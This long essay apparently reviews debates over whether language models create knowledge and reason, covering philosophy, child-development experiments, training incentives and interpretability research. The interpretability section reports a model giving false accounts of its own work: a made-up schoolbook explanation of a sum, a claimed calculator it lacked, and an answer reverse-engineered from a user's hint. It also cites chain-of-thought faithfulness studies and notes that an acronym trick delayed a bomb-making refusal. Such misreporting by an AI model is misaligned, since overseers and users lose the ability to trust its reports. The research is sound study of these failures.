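Felin and Holweg's main idea is what they call data-belief asymmetry, a gap between how strongly someone believes something and how well the existing evidence supports it. They argue that new knowledge often depends on such gaps, which psychologists usually treat as biases. In their view, someone has to believe an idea before anyone will look for the evidence, and they use powered flight as an example.

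Around 1900, most of the evidence seemed to be against human flight. People had tried for centuries and failed. The scientist Joseph LeConte argued in 1888 that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds, and that the heaviest, such as bustards, struggle to take off. The physicist Lord Kelvin had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died in 1896 while trying to fly, and in 1903 the American scientist Samuel Langley failed in front of a large audience. The *New York Times* estimated that success might take one million to ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

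Wilbur Wright had described himself as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". According to Felin and Holweg, this belief led the brothers to look at different facts. LeConte had looked at how much birds weigh, while the Wrights watched how birds position their wings as they bank and turn. They studied why earlier machines had failed, and divided the task into three problems: lift, propulsion and steering. To solve the problem of lift, they built a wind tunnel and measured how much lift wings of different shapes produced at different angles, whereas Lilienthal had tested only one shape. What they learned about wings and air pressure also helped with steering, which they achieved partly by twisting the wings. They asked the US Weather Bureau for somewhere with steady wind and soft sand, and chose Kitty Hawk in North Carolina from its suggestions. Because they believed in flight,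 they looked for and found evidence for it that hadn't existed before.

The Wright brothers' story is a better argument for experiments than for believing things beyond the evidence. Langley and Lilienthal believed in flight too, and the Wrights learned which of their own ideas were right by using a wind tunnel. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose an example in which the unpopular belief turned out to be correct, and that it is hard to tell in advance which beliefs are deluded and which are merely early.

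The brothers didn't need to believe more than the evidence supported, either. You can give an idea a one in twenty chance of working and still test it, if the test costs little and success would be very valuable. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by how willing someone is to act on it, which blurs the difference between thinking something is likely and thinking it is worth a try. They also write that "No rational Bayesian should have believed in heavier-than-air flight". A Bayesian uses the rules of probability to adjust how strongly she believes things as evidence comes in. But LeConte's argument against flight was weak by any standard, because a limit on what muscles can lift is little evidence about what engines can lift.

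Felin and Holweg's point about experiments still holds. A model that only produces text can't build a wind tunnel, though it can do mathematics without one because checking a proof requires no new measurements. They also rank the ability to formulate a problem above the ability to solve it. The Wrights identified the three problems they had to solve themselves, while the unit distance model started from a question Erdős posed in 1946.

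### Variation and selection

Deutsch's view of evolution makes it hard for him to deny that models create knowledge of some kind. He holds that genes contain knowledge. A bird's genes, for example, encode a wing shape that produces lift, though the bird doesn't understand lift. Mutations produced wings of slightly different shapes, and natural selection kept the ones that worked. So variation and selection can create knowledge without anyone understanding it.

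The American psychologist Donald Campbell applied the same idea to human thought in 1960. He described discovery as blind variation and selective retention, meaning that people produce ideas without knowing which will succeed, test them, and keep the ones that pass. Experts don't guess at random, but Campbell argued that their shortcuts are themselves the results of earlier trial and error. For example, people can detect a wall without walking into it because they have eyes, which evolved through natural selection.

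Reinforcement learning with checked answers fits Campbell's description well. The trained network plays the same role as the expert's shortcuts, since its weights retain the results of earlier selection. This would also fill the gap in Popper's account by explaining how a process that began with bad guesses can produce good ones.

One of the LessWrong readers expressed a similar idea, that creativity is "just search". Another replied that you could equally define sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms. The reply is fair, since the hard part is knowing where to look, and in 2012 nobody had a good method for working that out. Training a model on text and then on checked answers is at least a partial method.

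Deutsch can accept all this and still say that models lack explanatory knowledge, which is knowledge of why something is so. Campbell's description covers evolution as well as human thought, so a system that fits it might resemble either. The fit supports the results claim but doesn't settle the process claim. Explanations have what Deutsch calls reach, meaning that they solve problems beyond the ones people created them for. A bird's wing helps only the bird, but the Wrights understood lift, so they realised that a propeller is a rotating wing and could use their measurements of wings to design one. The unit distance proof does look like an example of reach, because the model applied advanced ideas about number systems to a simple question about points in the plane.

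Andy Masley argues on his blog that AI creates new knowledge all the time. He asked Claude, Anthropic's model, how many pieces of avocado toast would cost as much as renovating Union Station in Washington, DC, and it answered roughly half a billion. Masley counts this as a new justified true belief because Claude gave its sources, the answer appears to be true, and probably nobody had believed it before. He adds that two Google searches could have produced the same answer.

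He is right that this refutes the unqualified claim that AI can't create new knowledge. But the standard is too low, since a pocket calculator would meet it by multiplying two numbers that nobody has multiplied before. Felin and Holweg already accept that models produce new sentences that repackage existing knowledge, and they could classify the avocado toast example that way.

Masley suspects that the critics are really talking about new concepts, and he partly agrees with them. He finds it hard to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training text had hinted at them. One of his readers replies that people developed the idea of negative numbers in pieces over a long time, and that even Einstein had predecessors. If big new concepts usually come from many small recombinations of existing ideas, a model that can only recombine might still contribute to one.

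### What would count against each view

Deutsch wrote in 2019 that an AGI would have no fixed, testable criterion of success, though he expected people to recognise an AGI when they saw it. He has since accepted a test of sorts, in a conversation with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025. According to Windows Central's *GPT-8 will be true AGI if it solves quantum gravity*, Altman asked him to suppose that a future GPT-8 had worked out quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing.

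Deutsch cares about the explanation as much as the physics. In The Decoder's *True general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says that we know people are general intelligences from their stories, and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations". Windows Central objects that a system could solve quantum gravity without mastering other subjects, but this does not address his claim, because he defines generality by the ability to explain.

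So Deutsch has named an observation that would count heavily against him, because GPT-8 would come from the same line of work that he says isn't progress towards AGI. But the system's story wouldn't be enough evidence by itself, since a model can write a plausible account of its motives on request, and even its chain of thought isn't a dependable record of how it reached an answer. Researchers would have to find out whether the system chose the problem without being told to, and whether its stated reasons had affected what it did.

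The 2019 essay also contains a more modest test, although Deutsch doesn't present it as one. He argues that nobody can imitate a new and complex behaviour without understanding what its parts are for. Someone copying a neighbour who cuts a groove in a piece of wood and gathers dry kindling has to guess that the neighbour wants a fire. He wrote that no AI of the time could do this. Language models can now pick up an unfamiliar task from a few examples. Researchers could test his claim by inventing complex tasks unlike anything in the training text. If models manage them, either models understand something or Deutsch is wrong about imitation.

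It is harder to say what would show that a model is not creative. Deutsch thinks that for hundreds of thousands of years early humans could create explanations but invented almost nothing, because their cultures suppressed new ideas. He says that growing up in such a culture in effect reduced people to AIs. If so, a lack of new ideas doesn't prove a lack of creativity. He gives no way to distinguish a thinker whose training has suppressed its creativity from a machine that never had any.

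In 2024, Felin and Holweg cited François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of small visual puzzles that a system has to solve without having memorised the answers, because they thought that models still relied on memory. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 have since solved most of the original puzzles, which counts against Felin and Holweg's claim that a language model can't solve new problems. They had allowed in a footnote that future systems might reproduce human reasoning, and they can still point to the ability to formulate problems as something models lack. But they had called the models' limits structural, and the limit on solving new problems doesn't seem to have been.

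Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that bears on both arguments. Albergotti (2026), in *The link between AI for art and AI for science*, reports that his "Einstein test" is whether a model could rediscover relativity from only the evidence Einstein had. Today's models probably couldn't. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes him as saying in January that it doesn't matter how many Erdős problems a system solves, because proposing a breakthrough conjecture is much harder. The unit distance disproof four months later wouldn't meet his standard, since Erdős supplied the conjecture. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) reports his view that the ability to ask the right questions separates great scientists from good ones.

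The Einstein test is the 1633 thought experiment with a later date, and developers could run it by training a model only on text from before a cutoff. If the model succeeded, Felin and Holweg would be wrong, and Deutsch would find it hard to maintain his view. We would learn much less if it failed, because nearly every physicist who had Einstein's evidence also failed to discover relativity, and Deutsch considers all of them universal explainers. A fairer test would use smaller discoveries that several people made independently soon after the cutoff, because scientists less exceptional than Einstein could make them.

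People who think that variation and selection are enough should also say what would change their minds. Masley's avocado toast example can't serve as a test, because no future failure could make that answer less new. A better test is what models succeed at over time. If they keep solving problems whose answers can be reliably checked, but never produce a theory or a question that scientists want to pursue, Deutsch will have been right that something is missing.

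## The case that models pass on human knowledge and imitate judgement

Deutsch and his opponents disagree about whether a model could be a creative thinker. Other critics think a model isn't any kind of thinker and is better compared to a library. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025) that large models let people use information that others have accumulated. The article is by a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist.

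A cultural technology, such as writing or print, carries what some people know to others. A social technology, such as a market or a bureaucracy, condenses what many people know into something simple enough to act on. If a copper mine closes, for example, the price of copper rises, and a cable maker can use less copper without hearing about the mine. Farrell and colleagues think large models combine the two. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, whose letters shaped the model, and with the workers who rated its drafts.

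They accept that an artificial system could one day build and revise its own picture of the world, as brains do, but they deny that more data and computing will turn a large model into such a system. Two of them, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, repeat the point in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, where they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

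Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence and intellect. Intelligence belongs to a person and dies with her, while intellect is what a community has stored in forms others can use. Inventing the alphabet took intelligence, but millions of people who could never have invented it can learn it. Shalizi thinks models offer stored intellect, and he compares the fear that they will grow into uncontrollable minds to having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

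This view is compatible with the results claim, since a price can reflect a combination of facts that no single trader knows. Farrell and colleagues suggest that models may find unexpected connections between distant areas of knowledge. The unit distance disproof looks like one of these connections, since Wood thinks nobody had had a reason to bring together experts in the fields the model combined. But a catalogue would only have helped those experts find each other's papers, and somebody would still have had to work out the proof, as the model did.

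*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that cumulative knowledge requires someone to recognise how a new solution improves on earlier ones and explain it, so that others can build on it. Mathematicians did much of that work for the unit distance proof.

Shalizi also denies that models reason or plan, but a story he tells shows that a social arrangement can do something very like reasoning. In January 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted to try out the Logic Theorist, an early theorem-proving program, before their computer had arrived. They wrote its parts on index cards and gave them to Simon's wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out one subroutine, or supplied the contents of one memory, when another part of the program called for it, and in this way the group proved theorems. Shalizi uses the story to show how similar an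 organisation and a computer can be, but it also suggests that calling something a social technology doesn't settle whether it reasons.

### Imitation and truth-seeking

The psychological evidence for this view comes mostly from experiments with children. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, distinguish between passing on what others believe or do, whether or not it is right, and testing beliefs against the world. Children will copy every step of an adult's demonstration, including steps that plainly have no effect, but they also experiment. A culture needs both, because copying would be pointless if nobody ever discovered anything. Yiu and colleagues argue that language models are very good at copying but lack the ability to test beliefs against the world.

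They tested this by asking how to reach a goal without the usual tool. Suppose you want to draw a circle without a compass, and you have a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot and a stove. The ruler is more like a compass, but you can trace around the teapot. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time, adults 96% and GPT-4 76%. When asked which object goes best with the usual tool, all three scored between 83% and 88%. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, chose the useful object only 9% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 33%, so association seems to have led the model systematically to the wrong answer.

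GPT-4's result counts against models much less than its predecessor's does. GPT-4 scored only nine percentage points below the children, and a gap that small is hard to explain if training on text and images teaches only which things go together.

The second experiment used a machine that lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Under an "or" rule any blicket turns it on, and under an "and" rule the machine needs a combination of them. Both the machine and the word are invented, so nobody can answer from general knowledge. Four-year-olds figured out how the machine worked by playing with it. The researchers then described the children's results in words to several models, including ChatGPT, and the models failed to infer the right kind of rule.

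At least one newer model does much better. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, gave adults and six models four objects and let them choose their own tests. With 16 possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, there were 32 hypotheses. The "and" rule is harder because if the machine lights up for objects A and B together, either alone might have been enough. GPT-5 found the right objects and rule in 22 of 24 "and" trials and all 24 "or" trials. The adults did so in 34 of 51 "and" trials and 48 of 51 "or" trials.

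GPT-5's 24 trials repeated six arrangements four times each, which makes them weaker evidence than 24 separate problems. The six best adults also needed fewer tests than GPT-5 to solve the "and" version, averaging about 8.5 against 10.4. The other five models all did worse than the adults on it, each solving between 1 and 15 of 24 trials. So not all language models fail in the way Yiu and colleagues found, but most of the newer ones in this study still had trouble with the harder rule.

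The original comparison was also uneven, because the children had run their own experiments while the models received a report of someone else's. In the "and" version of the new study, adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects 69% of the time, compared with 45% for adults who only watched another person's tests. Samiei and colleagues add that models do not consistently do better when they choose their own tests, so the uneven comparison may explain only part of the original gap between children and models.

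Models' errors still give some support to the imitation view. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that model agents tend to assume "or" rules, as adults do but young children do not. A system that learned from text written mostly by adults could easily have picked up this habit.

### Form and meaning

The linguist Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a more basic objection in 2020. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning.

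Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one of the islanders itself. Small talk goes well. Then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it can't work out a useful answer.

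In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna put the same view more bluntly, calling chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". *Symbols and grounding in large language models* also locates the disagreement in meaning, while describing increasing agreement that language models are good models of grammar.

A current model would give the islander sensible advice because its training text contains a great deal about bears. Bender could reply that the advice came from people who had met bears. The blicket task is a better test, since no text describes which of the four objects work in a particular game. GPT-5 had to connect a new word with objects and events, and use what it learned to choose its next test. But if meaning requires an intention to communicate, this success doesn't show that the model grasps meaning, and the question becomes whether models have intentions.

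The argument also applies only to systems that learn from form alone. Bender and Koller expect that a model trained on Java programs, without ever seeing what any program does when it runs, could not learn to execute them. But developers now let models write code, run it and learn from the results, which the model in the example never sees. In mathematics, models can learn more from form alone, because a program such as Lean can check a proof without any information about what the symbols stand for.

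### Seven differences and "Epistemia"

Bender's argument is about language, but judgement also involves deciding what to believe. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) divide human judgement into seven stages and describe a difference between people and models at each one. They claim that models only imitate the outward form of judgement.

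| Difference | What they say of people | What they say of models |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and a social situation | Start from text |
| Parsing | Take in a scene, with its objects and intentions | Cut text into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories, intuitive physics and psychology, and learned concepts | Use statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Have emotions and goals that guide them | Have no aims of their own |
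| Causality | Reason with causal models | Rely on correlations |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always produce an answer |
| Value | Make commitments and have something at stake | Predict tokens and have nothing at stake |

Some of these differences are real. No current model grew up in a family or has to live with the consequences of bad advice. The parsing comparison is less fair, because it sets a person's finished understanding of a scene against the first mechanical step in a model. The human counterpart of cutting text into tokens is something like the retina turning light into nerve signals. How a system splits a word doesn't determine how later stages interpret it, even if a model receives "therapist" as "the rapist", as Quattrociocchi and colleagues say it might. GPT-5's blicket results are evidence against the causality claim, at least in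 small artificial problems, because the model had to choose interventions and learn from them.

They use the word "Epistemia" for when plausible language takes the place of evaluating a claim. Someone who searches the web for whether two medicines are safe together gets a list of pages and has to decide which to believe. If she asks a chatbot instead, she gets one fluent paragraph and may feel that she knows the answer without having weighed any evidence. They note that people tend to treat fluency and confidence as signs of credibility, which normally works well enough with other people. They think Epistemia is harmful even when the answer is true, because nobody has judged whether it is.

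A patient who accepts her doctor's diagnosis hasn't judged the evidence either. Quattrociocchi and colleagues would answer that a doctor forms and revises beliefs and so can deserve trust, whereas a model can't. But people reasonably rely on thermometers, which have no beliefs, because they know how often thermometers are right. The danger of Epistemia is greatest where users don't know how often a model is right and judge its answers by the prose. That is a good reason to be cautious about models even if some of them do reason.

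Quattrociocchi and colleagues recommend testing whether models handle uncertainty, respond to interventions and decline to answer when they should. They also say that Epistemia persists even when a model's outputs are accurate and well calibrated, so it is hard to see how a model that passed those tests could change their minds.

### Text as a walk on a graph

Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their main technical argument on how a model produces text. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. They represent the tokens as points on a graph, joined by arrows whose weights are the probabilities of moving from one token to another. In this picture, an answer is a random walk, and its conclusion is where the walk stops. They infer that nothing inside the model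 distinguishes true continuations from false ones.

They call this walk a time-inhomogeneous Markov process on the graph, which means the probability of each move can depend on the current point and the number of steps taken, but not on the route. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Japan is" have the same length and end with the same word, so such a process would have to give both the same probabilities for the next word, whereas a language model continues the first with "Paris" and the second with "Tokyo".

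The formula P(w | c) avoids the problem because it uses the whole text. But then each point on the graph must be an entire text rather than a token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Nobody could store the arrows between them, so the network must calculate each set of probabilities as needed. A graph with every arrow filled in would be much like Maudlin's look-up table, which no real model could contain.

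The walk describes only the output of that calculation. A calculator that printed the answer to 17 × 23 one digit at a time would assign probability 1 to the digit 3, then to 9, then to 1. We could draw this as a walk among digits, but the drawing would leave out the multiplication.

In fact, the description fits every source of text. By the rules of probability, the probability of a whole text is

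P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

When a mathematician dictates a proof, each word she might say next has some probability, given what she has said already. One could model her dictation as a random walk too, and nobody would conclude that she has no beliefs about the theorem. The sampling step in a language model does treat true and false words alike, because it uses only their probabilities. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether the computation behind those probabilities also treats true and false words alike.

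### What the training rewards

Yiu and colleagues make the related claim that nothing in training is designed to seek truth. That is a fair description of pretraining. Suppose seven in ten texts give the wrong answer to some question, and the other three give the right one. If nothing else in the context helps, the best possible predictor will assign a probability of 0.7 to the wrong answer, and more data of the same kind won't change that.

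Reinforcement learning with checked answers can make a model right more often than the texts it learned from. Suppose the model starts with a 0.3 probability of giving the right answer, and each attempt earns 1 point if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. The average reward is 0.3, so a correct attempt scores 0.7 above average and a wrong one 0.3 below. Training makes above-average attempts more likely, and if it goes well, the probability of the right answer approaches 1, even though most of the original texts are wrong.

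In a footnote, Shalizi accepts that training can aim at a different distribution from the original text's, and says reinforcement learning from human feedback does this to some extent. But human feedback rewards answers that raters approve of, which may be confident but wrong, whereas a checker that compares an answer with the correct one rewards being right. Yiu and colleagues themselves consider some forms of reinforcement learning closer to truth-seeking, though the two algorithms they tried on blickets did badly.

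This kind of training requires questions whose answers a program can check, which covers a lot of mathematics and programming but little history or ethics. A checker that tests only the final answer will also reward a bad argument that happens to reach the right conclusion. And people still choose the problems and build the checkers, so Farrell and colleagues can still call the whole arrangement a social technology.

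The scoring rule also affects whether a model says "I don't know". If that response and a wrong answer both score zero, guessing can only help. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, a model with probability p of being right expects p − 3(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only if p is above 0.75. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismiss a model's statements of uncertainty as linguistic constructions that reflect no internal signal of confidence. But to benefit from this rule, a model must say "I don't know" more often when it would have been wrong, which requires something in its computation to track how likely it is to be wrong. If models do learn this, their overconfidence comes at least partly from how developers score them, rather than from their architecture.

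### Knowledge in practices

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, agree with Quattrociocchi and colleagues that fluent text can pass for knowledge and that models are not knowers like us. But they object that the comparison sets a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions against a model without the search tools, reviewers and rules that usually surround it. Much of the contrast between the two comes from this choice.

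They also think the comparison makes people look better than they are, since people often mistake correlation for cause, express too much confidence and refuse to suspend judgement. The blicket study supports this view, since a third of the adults in the "and" version got the objects, the rule or both wrong, even though they could run as many tests as they liked. People become reliable partly through written records, repeated experiments and critics who want to prove them wrong.

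Their deeper disagreement is about where to look for knowledge. Quattrociocchi and colleagues look for it in the capacities of a single agent. Cabitza and Colombo think it arises in practices, where people interpret a claim, check it, dispute it and take responsibility for it. Astronomers can learn a great deal with a telescope, and historians with a database, even though the telescope doesn't see and the database doesn't remember its past.

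Cabitza and Colombo compare two doctors who use the same general-purpose model. The first consults the model on its own. The second uses it in a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary and shows where sources conflict. She must verify and sign each statement before it enters the patient's record. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call such additions partial mitigations, and warn that they can make a model more persuasive without making it understand anything. Cabitza and Colombo reply that the additions change how well founded the resulting claim is, regardless of what the model understands.

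They are right, and the unit distance proof is a good example. It counts as knowledge in large part because mathematicians checked it, and they didn't have to decide whether the model had beliefs to do so.

But the abilities of a practice's parts still matter when we consider the practice as a whole. Cabitza and Colombo compare generating text to the movement of a pen, from which we can't judge whether the legal argument it writes is sound. A pen contributes no ideas, though, whereas a model produced the mathematics of the unit distance proof before anyone checked it. If the second doctor switched to a worse model, her guideline and her signature would stay the same, but she would have more mistakes to catch. She could catch them only if she knew enough medicine herself, so the practice depends on what at least one of its members understands.

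## What happens inside a model when it reasons

The procedure a language model follows comes from training rather than from a programmer. Training sets billions of numerical weights, and engineers can read every one of them without learning how the model gets from a question to an answer. Interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, is the most direct way to test the process claim.

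Single neurons in a network are hard to interpret because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by training a second network to imitate the neurons of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The second network has 30 million "features", few of which are active at once. Many of them respond to something a person can recognise, such as Texas, or words that rhyme with "it".

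For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features strengthened or weakened which others as the imitation produced its answer. Since the graph describes the imitation, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they change the corresponding activity inside Claude and see whether the answer changes as they would expect from the graph.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person who didn't know this by heart would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Claude might do the same, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. In a graph of how the model's internal features affect one another, features for Dallas strengthen features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

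When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Claude named the capital of some other state. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. In the most convincing test, they ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, noted which features stood for California, and substituted those for the Texas features in the original sentence. Claude answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas would not contain Sacramento, so the model's representation of the state must have helped to cause the answer.

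The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas, so Claude reasoned in two steps and used a shortcut at the same time. People probably do this too, since a Texan can recall the answer with little reasoning.

Claude can also prepare for a word well before writing it. Given a first line ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They found such planning in about half the poems they examined. But in another test, a user asked Claude to join the first letters of four words, which spelled "BOMB". Claude produced the letters separately, and no feature for the whole word was active until it had written it. This is partly why Claude didn't immediately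 refuse to explain how to make a bomb.

Some features don't depend on the language of the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found mostly the same features active in the middle of the network. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a suitable synonym in each language. These features stay mostly the same when the prompt is reworded and affect what the model does next, as a belief would have to. But they represent single concepts, not complete beliefs such as that Austin is the capital of Texas.

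These are all cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism.

### Adding 36 and 59

At school, most people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Claude uses two routes at once. One estimates that the total is near 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

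The exact route uses something like the table of one-digit sums that many people memorise. The approximate route isn't part of the schoolbook method, although people do estimate sums in other situations.

Claude also uses the feature for adding 6 and 9 in text that contains no written sum. In a list of references, the feature helps Claude predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, because the volume numbers count up from 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. So Claude has learned a step of addition that it can apply to new material, not just a memorised list of sums.

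Claude explained that it got 95 by the method taught in school: adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer in that conversation and found the same two routes as before, so the explanation was false. They suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through the gradual adjustment of its weights, and that nothing in training made its explanations match how it adds.

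### Stated reasons and real ones

Claude explained the sum only after answering it. A chain of thought comes before the answer and feeds into it, so we might expect it to describe the model's reasoning more accurately, and sometimes it does. On a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that it was taking the root, and the graph shows that it did.

Claude cannot calculate the cosine of 23,423 unaided. In one test it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph shows no sign of any calculation. In another, the user asked it to multiply the cosine by 5 and suggested that the final answer was 4. Claude divided 4 by 5 and wrote down 0.8 as though it had worked out the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's working changed to match.

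Most researchers can't trace a graph for every answer, so they usually test from the outside whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer. One method is planting a hint in the question. If the model relies on the hint, its chain of thought ought to mention it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers tried this on DeepSeek-R1 with 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. We would learn very little from an overall disclosure rate here, since it would depend mostly on which hints the researchers chose.

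Researchers also cut the chain of thought short, reword it or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. If a wrong step doesn't change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that step.

Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint. Suppose you ask a model whether one river is longer than another, and then separately whether the second is longer than the first. It may answer yes both times, with a different argument for each. At least one of the arguments is then bad, and something the model hasn't mentioned may be deciding the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to think at length are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely so. DeepSeek-R1 also dates from early 2025, so newer models may do better or worse than these results suggest.

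People misreport their reasons too. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why, nobody mentioned its position. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Most people didn't notice, and many explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

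Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this position often infer a plausible reason from general ideas about why anyone would make such a choice. Claude's story about carrying the 1 may come about in a similar way. So a false explanation doesn't show that a model can't reason, any more than it shows that shoppers can't. But this comparison works best for explanations that come after the answer. A chain of thought is more like a mathematician's written working, which we would expect to have some bearing on her answer.

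### A workspace for reportable thoughts

You can say what you plan to cook tonight, but not how you keep your balance while you walk. Global workspace theory, an influential explanation of this difference, holds that the brain contains many specialised processes that mostly work separately, and a small shared workspace. Whatever enters the workspace becomes available to many of these processes at once, including those for speech and planning.

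Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something in Anthropic's models that does the same job. They looked for representations that the model can report, call up on request, reason with and use for many different tasks, while most of its processing goes on without them.

They began with reporting. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, h. Suppose you change h very slightly at one layer. This will slightly change the list at the final layer, h_final, from which the model calculates its probabilities for the next word. Gurnee and colleagues measured these effects at the same point in the text and at later points, and averaged them over a thousand texts:

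J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

The average captures what a state generally disposes the model to say, rather than what the model happens to say in one text. Multiplying h by J and converting the result into scores for words gives a list of words the model is disposed to say. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it counted to five. Meanwhile, the list included "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

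They report that the representations they found this way also have the other four properties. When they suppressed these representations, the model could still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement. This is good evidence that what a model is ready to say affects what it does.

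It doesn't follow that the model has a workspace like the brain's. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the model has no clearly separate processors competing for access to a workspace, and that information passes through its layers once for each token, whereas in the brain it circulates in loops. The theory also says that information enters the human workspace in a sudden burst of activity, and they couldn't tell whether anything similar happens in a model. In its basic form, their method finds only concepts that have a one-token name.

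The finding doesn't show that models have experiences either, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question. The word "consciousness" on the list is weak evidence of experience, because the prompt asked for introspection and the training text contains much human writing about consciousness.

The work has had some scrutiny from outside Anthropic. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, describe several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers. They say the Anthropic report changed during these discussions, partly in response to their questions. People outside the company can also examine lists of this kind for open models.

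### Language and thought

In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, fluency remained while reasoning got worse, and human brains show a similar separation. In 2024, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguished formal linguistic competence (command of a language's rules and patterns) from functional linguistic competence (the ability to use language in the world). Formal competence is enough to spot the error in "The keys is on the table", but seeing what is wrong with "She put the piano in her handbag" requires knowing about pianos.

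A network mostly on the left side of the brain responds strongly when people read or hear sentences and very little when they do arithmetic or solve logic puzzles. Some people who have lost much of this network to a stroke can barely speak or follow speech, yet they can still do sums and play chess. Since people can think with very little language, perhaps a machine could produce fluent language without much thought. Mahowald and colleagues considered the models of the time much better at formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, than at functional competence, which is the ability to understand and use language in the world.

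This is a good reason not to treat fluent prose as evidence of reasoning. A network trained on text might still learn to reason, because the text contains arguments as well as grammar. Mahowald and colleagues themselves thought that models might acquire separate parts for separate skills, either because engineers build them in or because they develop in training.

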